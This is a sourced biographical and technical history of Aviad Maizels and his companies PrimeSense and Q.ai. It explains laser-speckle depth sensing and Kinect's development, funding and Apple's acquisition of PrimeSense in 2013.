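# Aviad Maizels: from PrimeSense and Face ID to Q.ai

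## Maizels before 2005, and the optics behind his companies

Aviad Maizels is an Israeli entrepreneur who has co-founded two companies and sold both to Apple. He and four partners started the first, PrimeSense, in 2005 and developed a sensor that measures distance. Microsoft used the sensor in Kinect, the motion-sensing camera it launched for the Xbox 360 games console in November 2010. Apple bought PrimeSense in 2013, and many accounts trace Face ID, the iPhone's face-recognition system, back to the company. Globes' *Apple buys Israeli startup Q.ai* (2026) reports that Maizels founded Q.ai in 2022 with Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya. Apple bought Q.ai in January 2026. Q.ai's patents describe a device, worn at the ear or on a pair of spectacles, that works out a person's words from small movements of the facial skin, even when the person makes no sound. Both companies' patents build on the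 same physical effect, the grain that appears in laser light when it scatters off a rough surface.

### Training and military service

Maizels earned his bachelor's degree in computer science in 1998 at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, according to the faculty's notice, Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Aviad Maysles, a Graduate of the Faculty* (2026). The notice spells his surname in two nonstandard ways, but it is clearly about him because it credits him with the sales of PrimeSense and Q.ai.

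His second degree came from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. According to *Sixth sense* (2014), a profile in the institute's own Weizmann Magazine, he began studying there part time in 2002, while still in the army, and graduated with a master's in 2005. The magazine gave his age as 38 in September 2014. That makes him about 22 when he finished his Technion degree and about 29 when PrimeSense began, so the two institutions' dates are consistent.

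The record of his military service is vaguer. Wrobel interviewed Maizels for the Jerusalem Post in the month Kinect went on sale and reported, in *Israeli motion-sensing device shakes up gaming industry*, that he had headed a technological research and development section in an elite army intelligence unit. Goldenberg (2010), in the Associated Press story *Kinect's Israeli partner sees a remoteless world*, also reports that he worked on research for military intelligence. Neither journalist names the unit or describes what the section built. Engadget's *Life after Kinect* (2013) describes all five founders as coming out of "mandatory stints" in the army, which probably understates his service. Most Israeli conscripts enter at 18 and leave in their early twenties, but Maizels was still serving at about 26 and at some point ran a section. Most likely he studied first and served afterwards,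 a route the army offers some recruits, and then stayed on, though neither the Technion nor Weizmann confirms this.

Maizels told Engadget that he met three of his co-founders, Ophir Sharon, Tamir Berliner and Dima Rais, in military research and development. The fourth, Alexander Shpunt, was a friend of a friend. According to Wrobel, Shpunt had served in an air force research unit.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir supervised Maizels at Weizmann, with Simon Litsyn of Tel Aviv University as co-supervisor. According to *Adi Shamir*, a short biography from the science summit GYSS, Shamir created the RSA algorithm, a standard way of securing messages online, with Ron Rivest and Leonard Adleman, and received the 2002 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Maizels told Weizmann Magazine that he took Shamir and Litsyn as role models because they managed to "balance academia and industry".

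The thesis was on error correction, the study of how to add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it when parts arrive damaged. The simplest scheme sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority value. Better schemes permit only messages that differ from one another in many places, so a damaged message still resembles the original more than any other permitted message.

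Nothing connects the thesis itself to the later sensor, though the two involve similar problems. A camera that must find one patch of a known random pattern in a noisy picture is also deciding which of many candidates a damaged sample came from. Weizmann Magazine lists information theory, the field to which error correction belongs, among the ingredients of PrimeSense's technology. The computer-science bibliography dblp also lists a 2008 conference paper by Litsyn and Shpunt on the "peak sidelobe level" of binary sequences, a measure of how closely a sequence can resemble a shifted copy of itself. This matters when locating a pattern by sliding it along a reference until it matches. Both Engadget and Goldenberg credit Shpunt with the sensor's original design, and Goldenberg adds that it built on other people's work on speckle.

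### What the evidence consists of

Maizels talked to reporters readily while PrimeSense was looking for customers. He met Engadget's writer twice in 2013. He told Wrobel that the aim was "a platform that sees and is unseen", with no remote control to lose and no buttons to push. Interviews like these are the best source for how the founders met and what they wanted, but the founders were recalling events from up to eight years earlier and had a product to sell.

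Globes' *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit*, published the day after news of the second sale, calls Maizels "a shadowy figure" who has avoided the media since 2013, the year of the first sale. The Weizmann profile, from September 2014, is a friendly exception. Q.ai also worked in secret the whole time it was independent. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) reported that Apple did not disclose the price. Apple also did not say how it would use the technology, according to Reuters.

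Q.ai's investors have been more forthcoming. *Making Technology Disappear*, a post by Google's venture capital arm, GV, gives the years of two funding rounds and describes how the company worked during the war that began in October 2023. GV sat in weekly meetings with the team, so it knows things that reporters do not. It also made money on the sale and has an incentive to make the founders look exceptional. The post calls PrimeSense's technology "the foundation" of Face ID but gives no technical evidence.

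The money figures need even more caution. The Financial Times put Q.ai's 2026 price at close to $2 billion, while the Technion's notice put it at about $1.5 billion. The $350 million usually given for PrimeSense is also an estimate, and Weizmann Magazine labels it as one. Globes' figures for what Q.ai's founders and investors each received are based partly on PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies' finances.

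Patents are the most reliable source for dates and for how the devices work. An applicant has to name the inventors and describe the invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it, and the filing dates are public. The earliest filing behind PrimeSense's first patent family, for example, is a provisional application of 30 March 2005, months before the founders set up the company. But applicants describe as many variants as they can think of, and a company may sell none of them, so a patent does not establish whether anyone built the device or how well it worked.

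### Coherent light and speckle

Light is a wave, and laser light is coherent, which means its waves keep a fixed relation to one another. Where two of them meet crest to crest, they will still meet crest to crest a moment later. In an ordinary lamp, countless atoms emit light independently, so the crests and troughs of their waves don't stay aligned.

A laser spot on a painted wall looks grainy because it is full of tiny bright and dark points, called a speckle pattern. Even if the wall feels smooth, it is rough on the scale of a wavelength of light, which is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Light reaching a point in front of the wall has come from many small bumps, along paths of slightly different length. The waves reinforce each other where they arrive in step, making bright points, and cancel where they arrive out of step, leaving dark ones. Lamplight interferes too, but its pattern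 changes so fast that an eye or a camera registers only the average. A laser's pattern stays still as long as the laser, the surface and the viewer do.

The surface can also be something that light passes through. PrimeSense's first patent application, by Zalevsky, Shpunt and colleagues (2010), in *Method and System for Object Reconstruction*, uses a diffuser, which can be as simple as a piece of ground glass in front of a laser. (Maizels is one of its four inventors.) The glass delays different parts of the beam by random amounts, and a speckle pattern spreads out into the room beyond. The application gives the average width of the grains as

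Δx = λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance from the diffuser, and D the width of the laser spot on the diffuser. Take a wavelength of 850 nanometres, a spot one millimetre wide and a person standing two metres away: the grains are about 1.7 millimetres across. Their length along the beam is λ(L/D)², or about 3.4 metres with the same numbers. Each grain is a long thin streak, in other words, and the pattern stays sharp over several metres of depth without any focusing. A wider spot gives finer, shorter grains, so the designer can tune the pattern by moving one lens or changing one aperture.

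### Primary speckle and the depth map

Zalevsky and colleagues call this projected pattern "primary" speckle. It forms inside the projector, and the object only acts as a screen for it. Because the pattern is random, any reasonably large patch looks different from its neighbours, so a computer can recognise that patch in a camera's image. The patch's sideways shift in the image gives the distance to the surface it landed on.

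Repeating this across the whole picture produces a depth map, an image in which each pixel records distance instead of colour. Another PrimeSense patent, *Depth mapping using time-coded illumination*, defines a depth map as a three-dimensional profile of an object's surface. If someone reaches towards the camera, their hand has smaller distance values than their chest, whatever the colour of their sleeve and however dark the room. Software can therefore separate a person from a sofa much more easily than it could in an ordinary photograph.

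PrimeSense projected its speckle pattern in near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum and is invisible to people. Ordinary silicon camera chips can detect it, which helped keep the hardware cheap. Goldenberg was told that PrimeSense's camera was much like the one in any webcam.

### Secondary speckle and silent speech

When laser light hits a rough object, the surface scatters it again and creates a new pattern called secondary speckle. This was a problem for PrimeSense because it overlaid the projected pattern that the camera had to record. Zalevsky and colleagues suggest suppressing it by making the camera lens much wider than the laser spot on the diffuser. The secondary speckle grains on the camera chip are then far finer than the projected ones, so they tend to average out within a pixel. In the application, the projected grains are preferably at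 least two pixels across.

Q.ai's patents use speckle, which PrimeSense had treated as noise, as a signal. In *Detection of Silent Speech*, Maizels, Barliya and colleagues (2026) claim a device that directs coherent light at the face and senses the secondary speckle coming back from the skin. Speckle is attractive for its sensitivity, since its pattern changes when a movement alters the light's path by a fraction of a wavelength. By comparison, Goldenberg reported that PrimeSense's camera could separate depths a little under an inch apart at seven feet.

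Patents from both companies are connected to Zeev Zalevsky, an optics researcher at Bar-Ilan University. He is the first-named inventor on the PrimeSense application. By the start of 2010, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser-Speckle Imaging* (2010), researchers had used moving laser speckle on a person's face to reconstruct their speech from 100 metres away, and speckle on a chest to detect a heartbeat. The magazine credits Zalevsky for its picture of the results. Q.ai's patent cites a later Zalevsky patent, *Method and system for non-invasively monitoring biological or biochemical parameters of individual* (2019), as an example of earlier work on reading the body from speckle. The citation links Q.ai's invention to research led by one of Maizels's former co-inventors, but it is not evidence that Zalevsky had any part in Q.ai.

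Silent speech means words that a person mouths or articulates without making a sound. Q.ai's patent claims a method for sensing skin movement, without touching the skin, as someone articulates words "without vocalization". Some researchers use the term for internal articulation, which may involve no movement that another person could detect. MIT's *Wearable Non-Invasive Silent Speech Interface* describes electrodes on the skin that pick up the faint electrical activity this produces in the speech muscles. A laser aimed at the cheek, by contrast, requires at least a slight movement of the cheek.

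The optical method in the patent reads words that the wearer has already begun to form with the muscles of the face. It does not read thoughts. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins nevertheless looked forward to an input device that "taps into our thoughts" in the memo justifying its 2023 investment, an extract of which Hamid (2026) published in *Celebrating Q*.

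## 2005 to 2006: PrimeSense builds a depth sensor

By 2005 Maizels, Shpunt, Sharon, Berliner and Rais had left military service and had no jobs to go to. Maizels told Engadget that he got them together to "come up with the next big thing". They were all in their twenties, according to Wrobel, and most of them played video games, so they started with games. Maizels thought the games industry had gone stale because each new game repeated the stories and actions of the last. The group wondered what it would be like to swing an empty hand as if it held a sword, or to dodge a bullet by ducking.

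For any of this to work, the machine had to see the player. The founders decided that sight was the most important sense for machines as well as people, and named the company after it. Berliner told Engadget that their wider ambition was to make technology work the way his younger brother once expected a VCR to. When Berliner was a child, his five-year-old brother asked him to write the title of a Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles episode on a blank video cassette, believing that the VCR would then play the episode.

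Maizels ran the business. Sharon and Shpunt built the hardware, Shpunt and Rais handled the physics and algorithms, and Rais and Berliner wrote software. In early 2006 they hired Ziv Hendel, who worked on software and demonstrations and did so much that Berliner considers him an honorary co-founder.

### The first prototypes

The founders had short-range prototypes working in about September 2005. Engadget reports that they had formed the company roughly a month earlier, while Weizmann Magazine dates the founding to late 2005, when they pooled their savings to rent a couple of conference rooms in a Tel Aviv office building. Friends and colleagues lent them some of the equipment. By December they had a prototype that could follow a whole person from a few feet away. In one demonstration, a figure on the screen danced or played the piano in step with the person in front of the sensor. In others,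 the player's body controlled a skateboard or a car.

A month is very little time to build a new kind of sensor, and the patent filings suggest that some of the work was older. In the patent's description, Zalevsky and colleagues claim a provisional application of 11 October 2005 as well as the one from March. The patent's front page and its European record list only the October filing, so it is unclear how much of the invention the March filing contained. If it already described the speckle method, the optical idea was about five months older than the company. The founders told Engadget that they began with a question about games and arrived at the sensor after months of trial and error. Both accounts could be true if the founders were already working together before they formally set up the company.

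### Zalevsky's part

Only two of the five founders, Shpunt and Maizels, are among the patent's four inventors. The other two inventors are Zalevsky, then a senior lecturer at Bar-Ilan, and Javier García of the University of Valencia.

In his *Resume*, Zalevsky (2026) calls himself "one of the inventors of the optical sensor" in Kinect and cites this patent. He does not list PrimeSense among the ten companies he founded, so he was probably an outside partner. He stayed involved after the first filing, though, and patented a follow-up with Shpunt, *Three-dimensional sensing using speckle patterns* (Shpunt and Zalevsky, 2013). Its own provisional application dates from 24 March 2006, ten days after the main filing. Zalevsky was a project officer in the air force's research and development department from 1996 to 2001. He may have met Shpunt, another air force researcher, there, but that is a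 guess.

Accounts of who deserves the credit differ widely. The Society for Imaging Science and Technology gave Zalevsky an award in 2015 for "the invention of the Kinect", according to the CV. That overstates his role, since Kinect also needed a chip, a redesigned projector and a lot of Microsoft's software. Engadget and Goldenberg, who relied on interviews with the company, credit Shpunt and do not mention Zalevsky. The patents suggest that the two men developed the optics together.

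The patent's reference list includes earlier work on similar methods, such as a 1998 paper on mapping surfaces in real time by matching speckle images and a 1999 paper on measuring shape with projected random patterns. Zalevsky and colleagues described their own method as faster and simpler because it used a cheap projector, one fixed camera and a single picture.

### From speckle to distance

The method is a form of structured light, which measures depth by projecting a known pattern and seeing how it shifts in a camera's image. Zalevsky and colleagues make the pattern by shining a laser through ground glass. They first photograph it on a flat surface at a known distance and store the picture as a reference, which they need to do only once.

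The camera then photographs the real scene with the pattern on it. To find the depth at one point, the software takes a small window of the photo around that point, 16 by 16 pixels in the inventors' example, and slides it over the reference image. At each position it computes a correlation, a score for how well the two patches match. The shift is the sideways distance between the window's original position and the position with the best score. A surface at the reference distance gives no shift. In the inventors' set-up, with the camera to the right of the laser, the pattern moves right on anything closer than the reference distance and left on anything farther away.

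This works only if the pattern is random, or nearly so. If the projector cast identical stripes that repeated every ten pixels, a shift of three pixels would look exactly like a shift of 13 or 23, and the software could not determine which distance was right. Speckle doesn't repeat, and even a small window of it can take a huge number of forms. If each grain is two pixels across, a 16-by-16-pixel window holds about 64 grains, which allows 2⁶⁴ possible patches when each grain is either bright or dark. An unrelated patch will agree with the right one on about half its grains by chance, but on at least three quarters of them only about once in 26,000 tries. The correct match therefore stands out even when noise has spoiled some of the grains.

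Because the projector and camera sit side by side, the pattern shifts only along the line between them, so the software can search a narrow strip of the reference image for each point, which is faster than searching the whole image. The grains in the pattern grow in proportion to their distance from the projector, while objects look smaller in the camera's image in proportion to their distance from the lens. If the projector and the lens are about equally far from the object, the two effects cancel, and a grain covers as many pixels at four metres as at two. One reference image can therefore serve for a wide range of distances.

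Zalevsky and colleagues reduced the computation further by assuming that neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. Once the software has one confident match, it predicts that the next point will have nearly the same shift and tests only about five positions around the prediction. If none fits, the software has probably reached an edge, such as the outline of a hand held in front of a chest. It marks the edge and later starts again from a new point.

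The inventors tested this with a green laser, which made the pattern visible, and mapped a hand, a tilted plane, a basketball and a toy elephant at video speed.

### The depth formula

The shift and the distance are related by

d = f·b·(1/z − 1/z₀)

where:

- d is the sideways shift of the patch in the camera's image, in pixels
- z is the distance to the surface
- z₀ is the distance to the flat surface in the reference image
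- b is the baseline, the gap between the projector and the camera
- f is the camera's focal length in pixels, which sets how large things look in the image (an object one metre wide and one metre away spans f pixels)

*Disparity-Based Performance Analysis of the Microsoft XBox Kinect* (Tralie, 2014) derives the formula from similar triangles. When a ray of light from the projector makes a dot on a surface, the dot's position in the camera's image is f·b/z plus an amount that depends only on the ray's direction. Moving the surface doesn't change that direction, so subtracting the reference position cancels the second amount and leaves the difference between f·b/z and f·b/z₀. If the baseline b were zero, the pattern would look the same to the camera at any distance, so the projector and camera have to sit apart.

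PrimeSense did not publish the Kinect's focal length or baseline, but outsiders measured them. For *Technical description of Kinect calibration*, Konolige and Mihelich photographed chessboards with several Kinects and found a typical focal length of 580 pixels and a baseline of about 7.5 centimetres. The product of the two is 43.5 pixel-metres.

If a player standing 2.0 metres from the Kinect leans forward to 1.9 metres, the pattern on their chest shifts by 43.5 × (1/1.9 − 1/2.0), or about 1.1 pixels. (The reference distance drops out because both positions are compared with the same reference image.) If the player instead moves from 4.0 metres to 3.9, the shift is only about 0.28 pixels. The same ten-centimetre movement produces about a quarter of the shift at twice the distance.

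This happens because the shift depends on 1/z, which changes more slowly as z grows. The lines from the projector and the camera to a faraway dot are almost parallel, so moving the dot a little farther barely changes the angle between them.

The camera can only measure a shift so finely. Konolige and Mihelich estimate that the Kinect works in steps of an eighth of a pixel, although they call their account of its depth calculation a "best guess" from studying the device's output. Ten centimetres is then worth about nine steps at two metres and only two at four. The smallest difference in depth that the sensor can register is roughly

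Δz ≈ z²/(8·f·b)

or 2.9 millimetres at one metre, 2.6 centimetres at three and 7.2 centimetres at five.

Measurements support this. In *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012) pointed a Kinect at a flat door from distances of half a metre to five metres. The door appeared in the data as separate layers, about 2 millimetres apart at one metre, 2.5 centimetres at three and nearly 7 centimetres at five. Random error also grew with the square of the distance, from a few millimetres to about 4 centimetres. They recommend mapping rooms from one to three metres away. The formula gives a separation of about half an inch at seven feet, which supports the company's claim to Goldenberg that the camera could distinguish depths less than an inch apart at that distance.

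A wider baseline improves precision. The inventors' own set-up had a baseline of 20 centimetres and could resolve about 15 millimetres at two metres. The Kinect's formula gives about 11 millimetres at the same distance with a baseline less than half as long, mainly because the Kinect measures shifts to a fraction of a pixel. But a wider baseline also makes the device bulkier and leaves more gaps where only the laser or only the camera can reach. Khoshelham and Oude Elberink found gaps of both kinds on either side of a box. They also found that the matching fails on shiny surfaces and that strong light washes out the pattern. These problems aren't very serious for a game in a living room, though they would matter outdoors.

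### From ground glass to "light coding"

PrimeSense called the technology in its product "light coding". It measured depth by the method in the first patent but used a different projector. A later PrimeSense patent by Freedman, Shpunt and colleagues, *Depth mapping using projected patterns*, describes shining light through a transparency, much like a photographic slide, that carries a designed pattern of spots. It explicitly distinguishes this from making speckle with a diffuser. Konolige and Mihelich report that the Kinect's pattern came from a set of diffraction gratings, finely structured optical parts that split one laser beam into many. Strictly speaking, the Kinect's dots were therefore not the ground-glass speckle of the 2005 invention, although engineers and journalists kept calling them speckles.

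A designed pattern gives the engineer more control. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the bright spots cover at most about 37 percent of the pattern, and preferably less than a quarter or even a tenth, because sparse spots are easier to pick out from noise. They also allow the pattern to be less random, and even to repeat, as long as the copies are farther apart than the largest shift the sensor will measure.

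The steps after the projector are the same as before. The processor compares each area of the picture with a reference image, finds the best match and converts the shift into a distance. Freedman and colleagues refer to the first patent for matching methods. Zalevsky and colleagues had also allowed for a different projector, since they mention a holographically made surface as an alternative to ground glass. The Kinect sensor therefore grew out of the 2005 invention but does not follow its design exactly.

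### Time-of-flight cameras and "good enough"

3DV Systems, another Israeli company, also had a depth camera. Goldenberg described its technique as similar to radar. It was a time-of-flight camera, which calculates distance from the time light takes to reach an object and return.

Time of flight is simpler in principle than structured light, but the timing is hard. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a hand moves one centimetre closer, its reflection arrives about 67 trillionths of a second sooner. An ordinary camera chip can't measure a difference that small, so a time-of-flight camera needs a light source that switches or pulses very quickly and a sensor built to keep up with it. But it doesn't need a wide gap between the light and the lens, and it doesn't have to match a pattern.

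PrimeSense's approach needs no such timing. The projector shines a steady pattern and the camera takes ordinary pictures of it, so the difficult part is the computation needed for the matching. A mass-produced chip can do this cheaply, and PrimeSense set out to design one. Goldenberg reported that 3DV's camera was "relatively sophisticated and expensive". She got her comparison of PrimeSense's camera to a webcam from a PrimeSense vice president, and she gives no prices for either camera. Konolige and Mihelich's examination supports his comparison as far as the parts are concerned, because they identify the Kinect's infrared sensor as a general-purpose image chip from Aptina. Engadget reports that Eedoo, a Beijing company, tried a time-of-flight camera in its games console before choosing PrimeSense's technology, but doesn't give the reason.

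The team changed Shpunt's first design over time to make the sensor cheaper. "It needs to be cheap, and good enough," Berliner told Engadget. He thought that people would not adopt it widely otherwise. An error of a centimetre makes little difference when detecting whether a player has raised an arm, though it would be a serious fault in a surveying instrument.

### The first funding

Israeli venture capitalists mostly backed security, business software and internet companies, and Maizels told Engadget that he and his partners were "super lucky" to find money for a games device. In siliconindia's *Prime Sense raises $9 Mn A round funding*, Avi Hasson, a partner at the venture firm Gemini Israel Funds, says Gemini put in seed capital about six months before the main round (around February 2006) because of the technology and the founding team. Engadget describes the early money as a bridge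 loan (short-term finance to carry a company to its next round), which may well be the same investment. The investors visited often, and Berliner recalled having to show them something clearly better each week.

Gemini also helped with "choosing the target market", according to siliconindia. The founders may have started with games because they loved them, but their investors evidently had a say in whether the company stayed in that market. Zalevsky and colleagues list endoscopy, phone cameras, burglar alarms and measuring the gap between cars as other possible uses for the technology.

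On 8 August 2006 PrimeSense announced a $9 million funding round led by Gemini and Genesis Partners. Globes' *3D imaging co Prime Sense raises $9m* described a 12-person company in Herzliya with no product yet, so secretive that its website displayed formulae and software code in mirror writing. Inon Beracha, who had run the chip company DSP Group, had replaced Maizels as chief executive, and Maizels remained president. Orna Berry, a former chief scientist of Israel and a venture partner at Gemini, became chairperson.

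Hasson told Globes that the investment was "far outside the box" for him and that the field had many skeletons in the closet. Beracha was more confident, saying that potential partners had responded incredibly well to the demonstrations and that he expected a large cooperation agreement within a few months.

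## 2006 to 2013: Kinect and the sale to Apple

By August 2006, when Beracha predicted a large agreement within months, PrimeSense had already shown its sensor to Microsoft. That March, Maizels and a few of his co-founders had taken a prototype to the Game Developers Conference to look for a business partner. It was their first time there, and Maizels told Engadget they could only afford a "garbage hotel". They impressed enough people to get a meeting with Microsoft in May at E3, the games industry's main show.

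They brought a white plastic box containing a colour camera, an infrared camera, a light source and PrimeSense's depth-sensing electronics. Alex Kipman, who worked on future hardware for the Xbox 360, was one of the Microsoft employees who saw it. According to Maizels, it was the best thing Kipman had seen in a long time.

### Microsoft hesitates

Nintendo got to the market first with the Wii, a console with a handheld controller that sensed movement, which went on sale in the US in November 2006. Maizels remembered being "terrified", because if the Wii was bad, people might give up on motion games altogether, and if it was good, they might see no need for anything better. He later decided that the Wii had helped PrimeSense, because games companies started looking for a way to go beyond it.

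Peter Moore, then head of Xbox at Microsoft, wanted a "Wii Killer" to present at E3 in 2007 and had two teams compete to make one, according to Kotaku's *The Kinect You Never Knew*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the project. One team, made up of Microsoft employees, used 3DV's time-of-flight camera, and the other, run by the games studio Hidden Path, used PrimeSense's sensor. The demonstrations included drumming in the air, shooting a basketball and fighting with a lightsaber. The most impressive one, from the 3DV team, turned everything in front of the camera into a three-dimensional mesh, so that a player could knock down a virtual wall brick by brick. But it was dull to watch, and the other demonstrations had problems too, so Microsoft showed none of them. Moore left soon after E3, and the work lost momentum.

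*Look Beyond The Obvious In Apple’s PrimeSense Buy*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, attributes Microsoft's interest in PrimeSense to price. Earlier systems had used $10,000 military-grade hardware, while PrimeSense insisted on off-the-shelf parts. PrimeSense evidently didn't win Microsoft over by outperforming 3DV's camera.

A cheap sensor was not enough for a game. Brian Murphy, a game designer at Microsoft, recalled that in the company's early tests the software could roughly locate a player's hands but couldn't follow a whole skeleton. In *Kinect*, the summary of a talk, the Microsoft researcher Andrew Fitzgibbon recalled that most people had thought full body tracking impossible with the computers of the time. In 2007 and 2008, "several elements came together" and Kipman decided it could be done. His small team used machine learning to find the player's skeleton in the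 data from PrimeSense's sensor, and its demonstrations persuaded Microsoft's executives to approve the project around the end of 2008, about two and a half years after the meeting at E3.

### The 2008 talks with Apple

In June 2008, while Microsoft was still undecided, a technology journalist happened to sit next to Beracha on a flight from Europe to San Francisco. The journalist later described the conversation in Cult of Mac's *How Apple Almost Got Microsoft’s Kinect Game Controller*. On his laptop, Beracha played videos of people controlling games and television menus with their bare hands. In one, someone flipped through a photo slide show by gesturing in the air, so smoothly that the journalist asked whether the video was computer-generated.

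Beracha said that he and his engineers had thought of Apple first. The year-old iPhone had popularized multi-touch screens, and PrimeSense offered something similar without the touching. He had already met with Apple several times. "Apple is a pain in the ass," he said, smiling. The company had asked him to sign a stack of non-disclosure and other restrictive agreements, and he didn't think he needed a deal badly enough to put up with them, since he could sell the technology to anyone.

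Gizmodo's *How Did Apple Let Kinect Slip Through Its Fingers?* (2010) retold this as a chief executive's search for a buyer. The original account describes Beracha looking for partners to bring the technology to market and doesn't mention Apple offering to buy the company. Both articles blame Apple's secrecy and legal demands, but they rely on a single conversation with one side, written up more than two years later. Apple may have had other reasons for not going further. Beracha's confidence was also partly salesmanship. He said he had signed leading names in gaming, but Microsoft didn't approve its project until about six months after the flight.

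### PrimeSense's part and Microsoft's

Microsoft unveiled the device at E3 in 2009 as Project Natal, which Kipman had named after a city in his native Brazil. The two companies announced PrimeSense's role in a joint press release, *PrimeSense Supplies 3-D-Sensing Technology to “Project Natal” for Xbox 360* (Microsoft, 2010). In it Maizels said that Microsoft's hardware engineers had developed the Natal sensor from PrimeSense's reference design. A reference design is a complete working example that a chip company gives its customers to adapt. This one accompanied PrimeSense's PS1080 chip, which calculated the depth map.

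Microsoft adapted the design for living rooms, adding voice recognition and a motor that tilted the sensor to keep players in view. It also built a small factory to work out how to manufacture the device, because nobody had made PrimeSense's technology on anything like that scale.

Most of Microsoft's contribution was the software that tracked players' bodies. A depth map doesn't show which points belong to an elbow or a knee. Microsoft trained its software on examples of human bodies to find them, as Scientific American's *Binary Body Double* reported in January 2010. Microsoft's *The Research Behind Kinect* credits researchers at four of the company's laboratories, in Redmond, Cambridge, Silicon Valley and Asia.

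This took a great deal of work, mostly on the software rather than the sensor. The software at first needed far more computing power than the Xbox 360 could spare, and engineers spent about 22 months getting it to run on a fraction of that. A former lead at Microsoft's games studios recalled that many of the early examples came from white men who worked at the company. The software had trouble with his wife, a tall Asian woman, and with pregnant women, because it had no data on bodies like theirs. Reliably detecting whether a player had jumped took the equivalent of two years of one engineer's time.

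PrimeSense had its own tracking software, NiTE, which could follow a skeleton or a hand and recognise gestures. Other companies could build applications on it. This probably explains why some accounts give PrimeSense too much credit for Kinect. For example, Globes' *Apple buys Israel's PrimeSense for $350m* (2013) describes the PrimeSense technology in Kinect as "both hardware and software". That is true of the depth calculations on the chip, but the body tracking on the Xbox was Microsoft's.

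### What Kinect sold and what PrimeSense earned

Kinect went on sale in North America on 4 November 2010 at $149. Within ten days Microsoft had sold a million worldwide, and Maizels told Wrobel that he thought the launch had gone even better than those of the iPhone and the iPad. By 3 January Microsoft had sold eight million in 60 days, an average of 133,333 a day. Sales passed ten million by March 2011, and Guinness World Records named Kinect the fastest-selling consumer electronics device. Wikipedia gives a total of 24 million by February 2013. Forrester estimated the final total at more than 30 million cameras, and Engadget, in a retrospective ten years after the launch, at around 35 million.

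Globes reported that PrimeSense's income from Kinect came to almost $200 million, but said its profits were uncertain. Dividing that income by 24 to 30 million devices gives roughly $7 or $8 for each Kinect. This crude estimate suggests that little of the retail price reached PrimeSense, although it supplied the central technology. At that rate, the company needed either enormous sales or several big customers.

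Games companies also had reasons to be cautious about Kinect. According to the retrospective, ten million cameras reached fewer than one in five Xbox owners, so a studio that made a game only for Kinect gave up most of its potential audience. Maizels complained to Engadget that players had split into two camps, "people who are hardcore gamers, and people who play Kinect".

### Life without Microsoft

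PrimeSense immediately began looking for other customers. It worked with ASUS on the Xtion Pro, a similar sensor for PCs. In November 2010, the month Kinect came out, it founded OpenNI (Open Natural Interaction), a non-profit organisation, with Willow Garage, a robotics company, and Side-Kick, a motion-gaming startup. OpenNI gave developers free software for working with depth sensors, and people soon used PrimeSense's technology outside games. A French research centre used it to stop its SAMI robot from bumping into things, Shopperception studied how customers behaved in shops, and Matterport turned scans of rooms into measured 3D floor plans.

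The American private equity firm Silver Lake led a $50 million round, which brought the total PrimeSense had raised to $79 million, according to Globes' *Gesture recognition co PrimeSense raises $50m* (2011). Beracha described the company as profitable and said it had 50 employees, though Wrobel had reported 130 two months earlier. Maizels said that PrimeSense was constantly getting acquisition offers but wanted to be part of an Israeli industry, and said "we don’t intend to be easily sold."

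PrimeSense had to get permission for the Silver Lake investment from Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, according to Shmulik Shelach's Globes commentary *Apple acquisition is a disappointment*. Microsoft was also preparing to do without PrimeSense, and in 2010, the year it launched Kinect, it bought Canesta, a rival maker of depth sensors. MacRumors' *Beyond Television* reports that people at the time thought Canesta's specialised chip had more potential, while PrimeSense's technology was more affordable. Shelach repeats, without vouching for it, an "urban legend" that Microsoft first made a generous offer for PrimeSense and turned to a rival when PrimeSense refused.

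In March 2012 PrimeSense laid off 50 of its 190 employees, with cuts in marketing, research and development, and operations, according to Globes' *PrimeSense fires 50 of 190 employees* (2012). Two years earlier the newspaper had ranked PrimeSense second among Israel's most promising startups and considered it a candidate for a Nasdaq listing. Maizels later told Engadget that the company was changing its plans for future products so as not to keep "riding on the fumes of old technology". The size and breadth of the layoffs suggest that PrimeSense also needed to save money, as Kinect's first rush of sales was over and PrimeSense's biggest customer was developing a replacement.

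Microsoft unveiled the new Kinect in May 2013 together with its next console, the Xbox One. It had developed the sensor in-house, without PrimeSense. Tal Dagan, PrimeSense's marketing vice president, said the decision showed Microsoft's commitment to 3D.

### Capri

PrimeSense bet its future on Capri, a sensor small enough to build into phones, tablets and laptops, and showed it at the CES electronics fair in January 2013. The company claimed that Capri was the world's smallest 3D sensor. It also said that Capri was ten times smaller than its predecessor, had three times the depth resolution and was 50 times better at handling surrounding light. The improved handling of light would have mattered a great deal for a phone, which people also use outdoors.

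All of these figures came from PrimeSense, and Engadget describes no tests behind them. The depth claim is the most surprising, because a smaller sensor has a shorter baseline and would normally be less precise. If "ten times smaller" refers to volume and Capri kept the same proportions, its baseline would be a little less than half as long. To get three times the resolution at the same distance, it would have to measure the pattern's sideways angular shift about six times more finely than before. A better camera and better matching might achieve that, or PrimeSense may have been comparing the two sensors at different distances.

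At Google's developer conference that year, PrimeSense demonstrated Capri scanning a room, including the furniture and people in it, and said it was ready for manufacturers to use. MacRumors thought it was still "rather large" and expected Apple to want something custom-built. Dagan imagined a phone that could measure how much his daughter had grown, or sound an alarm when a driver was nodding off. Four years before Face ID, Berliner talked about sensors in every room that would identify people so that they would never have to type a password again.

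Maizels met Engadget's writer at San Francisco airport after several days of meetings in Silicon Valley. He wouldn't say whom he had met or which manufacturers PrimeSense was talking to. "We're working hard on deals," he said.

### The sale in November 2013

Some of those talks may have been with Apple. Globes' *Apple confirms $350m acquisition of Prime Sense* (2013) reports that the two companies negotiated for 18 months, so their talks would have begun around May 2012, two months after the layoffs. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist first reported the talks in July 2013. On 17 November it reported a completed sale for $345 million without citing any sources, and PrimeSense replied that it didn't comment on "rumors or recycled rumors", according to BusinessTech's *Apple buys PrimeSense* (2013). Both companies confirmed the sale a week later. Apple added only its standard statement that it buys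 smaller technology companies from time to time and generally doesn't discuss its plans.

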